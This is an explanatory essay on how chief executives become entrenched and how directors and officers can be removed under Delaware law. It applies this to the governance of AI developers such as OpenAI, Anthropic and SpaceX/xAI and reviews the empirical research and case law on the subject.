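# Entrenchment and the Removal of Executives at AI Developers

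## Who holds power in a company: shareholders, directors and officers

In an ordinary listed company, where many unrelated investors hold the shares, the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can do so only indirectly, by electing different directors or voting out the present ones, and relying on the new board to make the change. Entrenchment is a manager's ability to keep this arrangement from working. An entrenched chief executive stays in the job even though the people entitled to judge the chief executive would choose a replacement if removal involved no expense or difficulty.

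Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems differ from an ordinary company in who holds power. OpenAI has a nonprofit above it, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and founders hold special voting shares at Meta, at Google's parent Alphabet and at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The effect of each arrangement is hard to see without knowing the ordinary rules, which come mainly from Delaware, where a large share of American companies incorporate.

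### From the shareholders to the chief executive

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a board of directors manages the corporation's business and affairs, or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders put up the capital and bear the risk, but directors run the company, a principle for which the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) cites *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware case later overruled on other grounds. Open Casebook, a set of teaching materials for law students, warns against assuming that owners must be in charge, because managing the business is the board's job alone. Every American state has an equivalent of section 141.

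Shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, which a company must hold. If the company has set no date and 13 months pass without a meeting, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. By default, under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, so a director who runs unopposed can win with a single vote. Companies may require more votes in their bylaws, and a director may sign an irrevocable resignation in advance that takes effect if they receive too few votes.

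Shareholders can also remove directors between elections, with or without cause, by a majority of the shares entitled to vote. If the board is classified, meaning its members stand for election in different years, shareholders normally need cause. Dispersed investors may struggle to use this power quickly, because only the board or someone named in the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting.

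The officers, the executives who run the company day to day, answer to the board. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers and the length of their terms to the bylaws or the board, and an officer serves until a successor takes over or the officer resigns or is removed. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five directors can meet and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. Acting without a meeting requires the written consent of every director, so a chief executive who also sits on the board can block it by declining to sign. A chief executive dismissed as an officer remains a director, because the statute gives shareholders the power to remove directors.

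Even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot appoint a company's officers directly. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) reports a case in which one tried, and the court refused to allow it. Shareholders can amend bylaws, but they cannot use that power to take over decisions that section 141(a) gives to directors. A majority owner who wants a new chief executive has to replace the directors first and let the new directors make the change.

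### What courts will review

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's introductory guide to its corporate law, explains loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation's interests without regard to one's own. Its examples of disloyalty include directors "taking unreasonable action to keep their director positions", which is entrenchment.

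The duty of care requires directors to consider the information that is material to a decision and to read critically what management gives them, but courts intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. The charter may also free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code it cannot free them from liability for disloyalty or bad faith. It can protect officers in the same way, except in suits brought by the company or by shareholders on its behalf.

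Courts apply these duties together with the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision and made it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out to have been unwise. The Delaware guide lists hiring and firing executives among the decisions the rule covers.

The rule protects directors who mistakenly dismiss an able chief executive as well as directors who keep a poor one. Protecting the second group does more harm to dispersed shareholders, because a suit claiming that the board should have acted starts from a presumption that the board was right to do nothing. The presumption can fail. If a majority of the board has a conflict in a transaction, the directors generally have to show that the transaction was entirely fair to the corporation. When directors act to protect their own control, courts apply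 a closer review known as enhanced scrutiny. But enhanced scrutiny requires a defensive act, so a court has very little to review when a board never replaces its chief executive.

### Charter, bylaw or agreement

A rule about who may remove whom can sit in one of several documents, and the choice decides who can later undo it.

Bylaws are a company's internal rules, and any bylaw that contradicts the charter or the statute has no force. Once a company has sold stock, its shareholders can change the bylaws. The charter may give directors the same power, but it cannot take the shareholders' power away. A majority of shareholders that can organise itself can therefore change a bylaw that protects a manager.

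The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It is much harder to change, so founders and trusts that want lasting control have good reason to write that control into it. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable, and then a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, so a charter rule stays in place as long as the board wants to keep it. If an amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes on it separately, so someone who holds the only share in a special class can veto the removal of its rights. If the charter requires a supermajority for some action, repealing that requirement takes the same supermajority.

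Shareholder agreements are contracts, either among shareholders about how they will vote or between the company and particular shareholders. Companies had been using the second kind to give founders and large investors vetoes over board decisions, but in 2024 Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, held that section 141(a) prevails over this market practice. A separate Delaware opinion concerned a founder whose approval the company needed for a range of significant transactions. The court thought that such a term could well be valid in a commercial agreement, but held that it violated section 141(a) as part of a governance agreement.

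Delaware's legislature changed the statute the same year. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now allows a company to promise current or prospective shareholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with a named person's consent, despite section 141(a). The promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a charter. A promise does not contradict the charter merely because the charter empowers the board to take the action. The wording could cover a promise not to dismiss a chief executive without a certain shareholder's approval. Directors would still owe their fiduciary duties, however, and it is hard to say how a court would treat such a promise in a contested dismissal. These agreements are also less visible than charters, because a shareholder who wants to inspect one must demand it under oath and show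 a proper purpose.

Anthropic's original design shows how these documents fit together. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft it as the company's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees held special shares that let them elect some of the directors. The trust's documents set one-year terms for the trustees, and a separate agreement with the company gave them access to information. The same amendment procedures covered all the documents, so nobody could quietly change one to undo a protection in another. The company has since changed parts of this design.

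### Ordinary corporations, public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Meta and Alphabet are ordinary for-profit corporations incorporated in Delaware, and the chain described above applies to them, except that their founders' shares carry extra votes. SpaceX is also an ordinary corporation, but it reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law governs its internal affairs, so Delaware court decisions do not bind it, though the basic division of power between shareholders and the board is the same.

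Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit corporation with shareholders, a board and officers, and Delaware's general corporate law applies to it except where the PBC rules add to or change that law. The main addition is Section 365 of the Delaware Code, which requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..."

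The balancing duty is weaker than it sounds. Directors owe no duty to the people who stand to benefit, so a member of the public harmed by a poorly balanced decision has no claim under it. Directors satisfy their duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter makes it so, and owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

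Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold enough stock. Open Casebook notes that in ordinary corporations the statute sets no minimum stake for a derivative suit (a suit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf). In a PBC, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock. Anthropic's move to the stock market brings its threshold down to $2 million, an amount many funds hold, while OpenAI's operating company keeps the 2% test as long as it stays private.

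PBC status slightly helps a chief executive who wants to stay, because it gives a friendly board more reasons that a court will accept for keeping a manager whom investors dislike. But it does not change who has the power to dismiss the chief executive. Any unusual distribution of power at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from special shares and charter terms, many of which an ordinary corporation could also adopt.

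The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft filing, confirms that the company will remain a Delaware public benefit corporation after it lists. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the amended prospectus gives Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company, 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board.

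OpenAI combines a PBC with a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates this structure to an announcement of October 28, 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, and the two share one mission. A PBC can also commit to more than the balancing of interests that the statute requires. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an analysis by critics of the restructuring, finds that OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. It also finds that only the nonprofit's board may appoint those directors, though others can also remove them.

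A nonprofit has no shareholders. In Delaware it is usually a nonstock corporation with members and a governing body that can, by default, amend the charter by its own majority vote. If the governing documents set no conditions for membership, the members are whoever may vote for the governing body. In that case, where directors elect their own successors, the directors are the only members and no one outside the board has a vote.

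### How a manager can defeat the board's power

The board can dismiss the chief executive, but this power is effective only if directors are willing to use it, know enough to see when it is needed, and can bear the consequences. A manager can undermine any of these conditions.

Controlling the board is the most direct route to entrenchment. A manager who holds the votes that elect directors, or who in practice picks the nominees, is judged by people who owe the manager their seats. The law does little to discount such directors' judgment. When someone has a personal stake in a transaction, section 144 provides that the person's nomination of a director, or vote for one, is not by itself evidence that the director lacks disinterest.

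Information control works even on an independent board. Directors learn about the company largely from its officers, and section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report. Nobody could run a large company without such reliance, but it means that a board can stay misinformed without breaching any duty. Each director has a right to inspect the company's records for a purpose related to the job, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. But it is hard for directors to know which records to ask for.

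Removal barriers make it harder for the board or the shareholders to act on a judgment they have already reached. Legal barriers, such as classified boards and supermajority clauses, mainly protect directors, and so indirectly protect the chief executive. Other barriers are practical. If key staff or investors would leave with the chief executive, three directors out of five may have the votes for a dismissal but decide that the company could not survive it.

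## Entrenchment: what it means and how it is measured

From outside, a board that keeps its chief executive because a dismissal would wreck the company looks the same as a board that is happy with its chief executive, since in both cases the same person stays in the job year after year. The difference, under the definition of entrenchment, is whether the people entitled to judge the manager would choose a replacement if removal had no downside, which nobody can observe directly.

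"Free" here means without any cost, including legal obstacles, disruption to the business and the risk that directors who vote for a dismissal will lose their own seats. Much of the empirical work uses a slightly different definition. *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) defines entrenchment as protection from removal or from its consequences, so a large payment to a departing executive counts even if it deters nobody from dismissing them. Under the definition above, the payment counts only if it helps to keep the manager in the job.

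A manager can be entrenched and never need the protection. An admired chief executive may have contract terms that would make dismissal ruinous, but those terms have no effect until the board wants to dismiss them. Good results therefore do not show that a board could remove its chief executive. Directors may also have considered a change every year and freely decided against it, so long tenure does not show that they were unable to make one.

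A popular founder whom the board could dismiss by a simple majority is still entrenched if the directors would prefer someone else but fear that half the staff would leave. The founder is not entrenched if the directors think nobody else would do the job better, however long they keep the founder. The test is what the directors would choose if they knew no staff would leave over the dismissal. It does not always give a clear answer, because the staff's loyalty may be part of what makes the founder good at the job.

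Suppose a weak chief executive's contract entitles them to $50 million on dismissal. If a replacement would add $30 million to the company's value, the board keeps the weaker manager, who is entrenched. If the replacement would add $80 million, the board pays the $50 million and makes the change. Entrenchment is thus a matter of degree, and one way to express the degree is how far a manager can fall short of a replacement without being dismissed.

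The hardest case is a founder who sells shares to the public after clearly disclosing that they carry little voting power and that the founder will stay in control. The buyers never had the power to remove the founder and could pay less for the shares because of it, so the founder has taken nothing from them and is not entrenched against them. The directors, however, can still dismiss the founder as an officer. If they want to do so but hold back because the founder would replace them first, the founder is entrenched against the board. The buyers also agreed only to what the founder disclosed, so their consent does not cover protections that the founder adds later.

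### Making oneself costly to replace

Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present chief executive and would be worth 110 under the best available replacement. If making the change costs 5, shareholders end up with 105, so a board acting in their interests makes it. Now suppose the chief executive raises the cost of the change to 15. Replacing the chief executive would then leave shareholders with 95, so the same board, still acting in their interests, keeps the weaker manager. Shareholders have 100 instead of 105, although the chief executive is no better at the job.

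*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models how managers entrench themselves. In the model, the board dismisses the incumbent when it expects a rival to earn more for the firm by a margin of C, which represents the board's leniency and lack of oversight. If the gap is 10, a board with a C of 5 dismisses the chief executive and a board with a C of 15 does not. Managers can raise C, for instance by influencing who joins the board, but the paper studies how they narrow the gap by spending shareholders' money on things that they can run better than anyone else.

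Such spending entrenches a manager only if it is hard to undo. Hiring ordinary workers does little to protect the manager, because a successor can dismiss them. A specialised plant works better, because the company could sell it only at a heavy loss.

A simple example shows why the manager spends too much. Suppose a $25 million plant would bring in $50 million under the incumbent and $40 million under the best replacement, while a larger $36 million plant would bring in $60 million and $48 million. Shareholders are better off with the smaller plant, which leaves $25 million after its cost, against $24 million for the larger one. But once the company has spent the money, the board can only compare what each manager would earn from the existing plant, and replacing the incumbent would reduce revenue by $10 million with the smaller plant and $12 million with the larger.

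In the model, the manager's pay, which includes perquisites and latitude as well as salary, rises with this lead. At the plant size that is best for shareholders, a little extra spending costs them almost nothing but still widens the lead, so the manager always builds a larger plant. In the basic model, only the manager's own shareholding limits this overspending. A chief executive with 2% of the shares bears 2% of the lost million.

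Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railway with cash to spare. A chief executive who knows railways will upgrade the line even if the shareholders would do better with a dividend, because a bigger railway needs a railway expert more. A manager whose skills no longer suit the business has a reason to buy another business that they do suit. They describe a marketing specialist who expects to lose the job to a cost-cutter and so acquires a company with established brands.

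The investment can also take the form of promises to employees, suppliers or customers that rest on the manager's personal reputation rather than a written contract with the company. The value of those relationships then depends on the manager staying. Shleifer and Vishny cite the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. Staff who would follow a departing chief executive likewise make that executive harder to replace.

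Earlier research found that a company's share price sometimes jumps when an executive dies suddenly, which suggests that shareholders would have gained by dismissing the executive earlier. Shleifer and Vishny reply that death and dismissal have different effects, because a dismissed executive can take relationships along, while after a death the company probably keeps many of them and stops paying for them.

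Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a board can prevent many entrenching investments by giving the chief executive some protection from rivals, or generous severance pay, so that he or she has less need to become irreplaceable. They support the model mostly with indirect evidence, such as loss-making acquisitions by managers who own few shares. They concede that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers pursue such projects because they enjoy them.

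### Ownership, charter provisions and company value

Researchers cannot see what a board would do if dismissing an executive cost nothing, so they look for signs of entrenchment in companies' market value. The usual measure is Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q means that investors think the company is worth much more than its plant and inventory, perhaps because of its patents or its managers.

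Managers who own more of a company bear more of the cost of their mistakes, but they may also become harder to remove. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, compared Q with the share of the company that the board owned in 371 Fortune 500 companies in 1980. After controlling for industry, size, debt, research and advertising, they found that Q rose by 0.062 for each percentage point of board ownership up to 5%, fell by 0.016 per point between 5% and 25%, and rose by 0.008 per point after that. A company whose board owned 25% had roughly the same Q as one whose board owned almost nothing.

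They interpret the falling stretch as entrenchment. Since a stake of 5% or 10% is rarely enough to win a contested election, they think it more likely that the entrenchment comes mainly from other things that protect managers and go together with larger stakes, such as being the founder, long service or a board full of insiders. When a member of the founding family was one of the two top officers, Q was on average 0.147 lower in companies that incorporated before 1950 and 0.467 higher in companies that incorporated later.

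The study covers ownership in a single year, and Morck and colleagues admit that their turning points are somewhat arbitrary. They also find the first rise suspiciously large, since Q increases by about 0.3 between 0% and 5% ownership when the sample average was only 0.85. They suspect that part of this increase occurs because successful companies give their managers more stock. Nearly all the later work has the same problem, because a company's value may affect its governance as much as the reverse.

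That work moved from ownership to legal provisions. In 2003 Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, scored American companies by counting how many of 24 provisions favourable to management each one had. As Bebchuk and colleagues recount, a higher score went with a lower Q and with lower stock returns in the 1990s. They doubted that all 24 provisions mattered and cut the list to six:

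- a classified board (also known as a staggered board);
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws;
- supermajority requirements for mergers;
- supermajority requirements for charter amendments;
- poison pills, which are rights that in practice stop a hostile bidder from buying more than a set share of the company;
- golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a change of control.

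They chose these six based on which provisions shareholders opposed. In 2003 and 2004, non-binding resolutions against classified boards passed in 91% of votes and those against supermajority rules passed every time, while most of the other 18 provisions attracted no resolutions. They checked their choice by interviewing six leading takeover lawyers. A company's score on the entrenchment index, or E index, is the number of these six provisions it has.

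Each of the six surveys between 1990 and 2002 covered 1,400 to 1,800 companies, which together made up more than 90% of the American stock market by value. Each additional provision in the index was associated with a Q about 4% lower, after adjusting for industry and controlling for the other 18 provisions, which showed no such association. Between 1990 and 2003, an investor who bought companies with a score of zero and bet against those with five or six would have earned about 7% a year more than standard risk factors predict. More than 300 research papers had used the index by May 2015, according to Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015).

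Bebchuk and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the provisions lower value, because managers of poorly valued companies have more reason to seek protection. Companies with high scores in 1990 still had lower values at the end of the 1990s and afterwards, even allowing for their value in 1990. When a company's score rose during the period, its Q tended to fall. Both results are consistent with the provisions lowering value. But the second depends on companies that changed their provisions, and hardly any changed their classified boards, which many lawyers regard as the strongest of the six. The choice of provisions is also a difficulty, because it drew on shareholder votes from the end of the period, when investors may already have learned which provisions went with poor returns.

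The debate over entrenchment came to focus mainly on classified boards. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, followed companies that adopted or abandoned a classified board over a longer period than earlier studies, and found no evidence that adopting one lowered firm value. Adoption was associated with higher value at companies engaged in innovation or dependent on lasting relationships with staff, suppliers and customers. They argue that a classified board helps a company commit to long projects, because its partners can trust that a new owner will not soon replace the management.

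Share-price reactions are mixed evidence too. Bebchuk and colleagues cite studies in which prices fell when companies announced a classified board and rose when they announced its removal, but they also cite researchers who think the concern is exaggerated. Prices may also react to other information in an announcement. For example, a company that adopts a poison pill may be revealing that its managers expect a takeover bid.

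The dispute extends to the indices as a whole. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) summarises research that revisits the E index with new evidence and rejects the idea that good governance simply means stronger shareholder rights. In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013) reported that the extra stock returns disappeared in the 2000s, though high scores were still associated with low company value. They attribute the disappearance to investors learning to price governance, which is plausible, but it means that the 7% was never a lasting penalty for entrenchment. On this evidence, companies whose managers have more legal protection tend to be worth less. Researchers still dispute how much of the difference the protection causes, and evidence from companies that changed their rules weighs against the view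 that classified boards are generally harmful.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Another approach is to count dismissals. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) quotes the finance professor Luke Taylor as saying that boards dismiss about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives a year, and that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was too few. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) tried to supply one by modelling a board that learns about its chief executive's ability from the company's results and weighs the expected gain from a change against its cost. The model produced as few dismissals as real boards do only when that cost was at least $200 million.

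In the example of the company worth 100 or 110, if the replacement cost of 15 is real, the shareholders are right to want the weaker manager kept. If 10 of the 15 is only the directors' reluctance to act, the shareholders would have 105 after a change instead of 100. Taylor concludes that most of the $200 million is entrenchment rather than a real cost to shareholders, and that removing it would raise shareholder value by 3% if everything else stayed the same. Taylor cautions that although boards keep some chief executives whom shareholders would rather see go, shareholders may have accepted a friendly board in advance to attract a talented manager.

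The estimate assumes that boards learn as the model describes. Real costs explain only part of boards' reluctance to replace chief executives, and the model counts the rest as entrenchment. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013) estimates that switching chief executives costs the median company 20% of its annual earnings and that the resulting loss is 4.8% of its value. It attributes this loss to companies and managers being unable to find their best match, which can happen without a captured board.

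Forced departures are also hard to count, because companies need not disclose why a chief executive left and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Researchers classify departures with rules based on press reports, timing and age, and typically label 13% to 21% of them as forced. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) instead estimates how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well.

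One method of estimating how many chief executives leave because of poor performance uses the departure rate at the best-performing companies as a baseline, assuming that people there leave for reasons such as age or health. It attributes any higher rate at weaker companies to performance. The main sample covers 2,727 departures over 23,399 chief-executive years at large, medium and small listed American companies between 1993 and 2011. About 8% of chief executives left each year in the top tenth of companies by stock return, compared with about 18% in the bottom tenth. By this method, poor performance caused 38% of all departures. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that no one leaves a top-tenth company because of performance. A second method without that assumption gives 55%.

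Departures classed as voluntary under the standard sorting rules occurred at a rate of 6.8% a year among the best 5% of performers and 13.7% among the worst 5%, which is hard to explain if they were ordinary retirements. If some were disguised dismissals, the dismissal rate that Taylor set out to explain was too low, and the cost he inferred from it may be too high.

Jenter and Lewellen also weaken the common argument that chief executives become more entrenched the longer they serve. Forced dismissals, as usually counted, fall from 4.6% in the second year of tenure to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, which earlier researchers attributed to growing entrenchment. But departures caused by poor performance fall only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Much of the apparent drop comes from classification rules that tend to count older executives' departures as retirements.

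None of this shows that boards dismiss enough chief executives. A departure rate of 18% means that more than four in five chief executives at the worst performers survive the year, and the figure includes those who left voluntarily. Boards that are willing to dismiss a chief executive can also be poor at judging when they should. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 1,590 departures between 1993 and 2001 and found that boards dismiss chief executives for bad luck. When the part of a company's performance that comes from its industry dropped from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the probability of a forced departure rose by about half.

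### Private companies and companies with a public mission

Most of these numbers come from listed American companies with a single class of shares, and the AI developers fall largely outside that group. Bebchuk and colleagues left out companies with two classes of shares, such as those built like Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, because founders with extra votes hardly need other protection. They also found that only one of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion in 2002 had more than three of the six provisions. Nobody had ever launched a hostile bid or a proxy fight against a company of that size, so its managers were safe without them. A low E score at a very large AI developer would be almost no guide to whether anyone could remove its chief executive.

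A private company such as OpenAI has no daily share price. Its valuation comes from funding rounds, in which a limited group of investors agrees a price with management, and investors who distrust the chief executive can stay away. Anthropic and SpaceX have had a market price only since 2026, which is too short a record for the comparisons that Bebchuk and colleagues made over a decade.

Even a perfectly accurate share price would be the wrong measure of entrenchment at a company whose directors are responsible for a mission. Suppose the board of a public benefit corporation keeps a chief executive who delays a profitable product for safety reasons. Tobin's Q falls, so the chief executive looks entrenched by the usual measure, though the directors may be doing what the charter requires. A chief executive who abandoned the mission might raise Q and look well governed. The definition of entrenchment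 still works here, because it refers to the people entitled to judge the manager, whether or not they are shareholders. But those people have no equivalent of a daily share price for judging how well the manager serves the mission.

This probably helps incumbents. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the board can dismiss a weak manager only if it can see that a rival would do better. Jenter and Lewellen found that even boards with a share price learn slowly. When success means something like the safe development of AI, directors may not be able to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 15. Morck and colleagues found that founders of young companies tended to add value, and they counted companies as old as 30 years as young, which would include every leading AI developer. However, this result is an average over industrial companies in 1980, and it measures value to shareholders.

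Counting dismissals does not help either, because the sample is too small. At the 2% a year that Taylor cites, five companies would together dismiss an average of one chief executive in ten years, so a decade with none would not be unusual. Better evidence for these companies comes from their governing documents, which show who could remove the chief executive, and from the rare attempts to do so.

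## Removing directors and executives, and the barriers courts allow

Shareholders have to change the board before they can change the chief executive, so a manager who wants to stay can obstruct the vote on directors, the choice of their successors or the dismissal itself. Delaware judges have been deciding which obstacles to allow for more than fifty years.

### Voting out a director

Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*) gives shareholders the power to remove directors with or without cause. Removal takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. If the holders of 30% of the shares don't vote, the challengers need more than 71% of the rest. Shareholders can vote at a meeting or, unless the charter forbids it, by signing a written consent form that counts as a vote.

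Under the Delaware Code's *§ 223. Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012), the remaining directors can fill a seat left empty by a removal unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. If shareholders remove two of five directors, the other three may choose successors who agree with them. Challengers therefore usually try to remove a majority of the board and elect replacements at the same time.

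Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board and so pushed out sitting directors without the vote that section 141(k) requires.

The power to remove directors without cause has two exceptions. One applies to companies with cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind a single candidate. If all nine directors on a board are elected at once, a little over 10% of the shares can secure a seat this way. To stop the majority from undoing that result, the statute bars removing a single director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director.

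The other exception, under which shareholders normally need cause to remove members of a classified board, matters far more in practice. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) notes that Delaware courts have set the threshold for cause so high that a would-be acquirer cannot realistically win a board majority by removing directors for cause. Poor results or disagreement over strategy are normally not enough. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the Court of Chancery also held that a director accused of misconduct must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before the vote.

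Directors elected by a single class of shares are protected from other shareholders, because only that class can remove them without cause. If one special share carries the right to elect three of five directors, its holder can remove those three at any time and for any reason, but investors who own every other share cannot remove them over a disagreement. The rights of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation build on this rule.

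Some companies have tried to add barriers that are not in the statute. VAALCO Energy, an oil producer, did not have a classified board, but its charter and bylaws let shareholders remove directors only for cause. In 2015 a group with 11.1% of the stock began collecting written consents to replace four directors, according to Rutan & Tucker (2017). Those four made up a majority of the board, which announced that any removal would be null and void, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016).

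Laster, the judge who later ruled against shareholder agreements, decided the VAALCO case from the bench that December. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains that he read section 141(k) as letting shareholders remove directors with or without cause unless one of two statutory exceptions applies, and that a company cannot add a third in its charter. Rutan & Tucker report that more than 175 public companies had similar clauses at the time. Many of these were probably left over from classified boards the companies had since given up.

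In 2009 the board of Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, adopted bylaws that allowed shareholders to remove directors only for cause and only by a two-thirds vote. In response to the VAALCO ruling, it dropped the requirement for cause but kept the two-thirds vote, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017). A shareholder challenged the two-thirds requirement in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017).

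Nutrisystem's directors argued that section 141(k) provides only that a majority "may" remove directors, so a company could require a larger vote. JD Supra reports that the court found this reading unnatural because it would leave the section with almost no effect. Under the two-thirds bylaw, holders of 60% of the stock could not have removed a director, though the statute gives that power to holders of just over 50%.

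The *Frechter* ruling covers bylaws. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) distinguishes supermajority rules that a company may put in its bylaws from those that are valid only in its charter. Delaware's statute expressly lets a charter require a larger vote than the law otherwise sets, so a two-thirds rule for removing directors is more likely to be valid in a charter than in a bylaw.

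### Dismissing an officer

The board can usually dismiss an officer at any time without giving a reason, although section 142 does not specify who may remove officers. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (Noble, 2015), a majority shareholder tried to use that omission, but the Court of Chancery stopped the shareholder from appointing officers.

John Gorman could vote a majority of the stock of Westech Capital, a Texas financial company, but a voting agreement determined who sat on its board, and three of the five directors opposed him. In July 2014 he used his votes to pass a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers. He then removed the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and elected himself to the job. Westech's bylaws gave the chief executive a board seat, so this would also have changed the board.

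Noble, the judge in the case, held the bylaw invalid. Gorman argued that it only set a procedure for choosing officers, but Noble thought choosing the chief executive was plainly a business decision, which belongs to the board. The bylaw also required the directors to carry out a removal immediately, even if they believed it would harm the company.

Gorman also failed to remove Salamone through the board. At a telephone meeting in February 2015, he and another director moved to dismiss Salamone, but Salamone and two other directors voted to adjourn before the board could vote on the motion.

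The bylaw in *Gorman* could not reserve the removal of officers to shareholders, but a charter can. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* notes that a company can do this with express language in its certificate of incorporation. This difference is relevant to SpaceX, which has a special clause about removing Elon Musk.

### Contracts that raise the price

An employment contract can promise a chief executive several years in the job, but the board can still end the appointment. If the dismissal breaches the contract, the company owes the executive money, and the amount can be very large. Courts almost never order a company to take a manager back, because they would have to supervise a working relationship that has already failed.

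Courts give boards wide freedom to set executives' severance. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him without cause about fourteen months later, which entitled him to severance worth roughly $130 million. Shareholders sued the directors who had approved his contract and his departure. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors but said the board's conduct had fallen well short of best practice. Shareholders who object to a chief executive's severance terms have little chance in court unless they can show disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence.

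Contracts with outsiders can have the same effect. Some loan agreements let lenders demand early repayment if directors the old board has not approved win a majority of seats. SandRidge Energy had about $4.3 billion of notes with such a term in 2013, when an investor asked shareholders to replace its board. The directors warned of the repayment risk but refused to approve the investor's candidates, even though approval would have removed that risk. The Court of Chancery held that the directors had probably breached their duty of loyalty because they had no good reason to think the candidates unfit.

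A promise to a shareholder can restrict a board more than a severance clause can, because it can require that shareholder's consent before the board acts. Laster's 2024 ruling on such agreements concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it listed in 2014, its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, had 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had an agreement that required his approval for many of the board's decisions, including the appointment and removal of senior officers. The agreement also required the board to recommend his choices for a majority of its seats, according to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*.

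A founder with 96.8% of the votes has little need for a veto because he can replace the directors. It becomes valuable once he has sold most of his shares and could lose an election.

Laster struck down most of the disputed terms, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on January 20, 2026. It held that the pension fund that sued had waited too long, and it did not decide whether the agreement was lawful. The fund bought its shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) attribute the outcome to laches, a doctrine that bars claims after an unreasonable delay.

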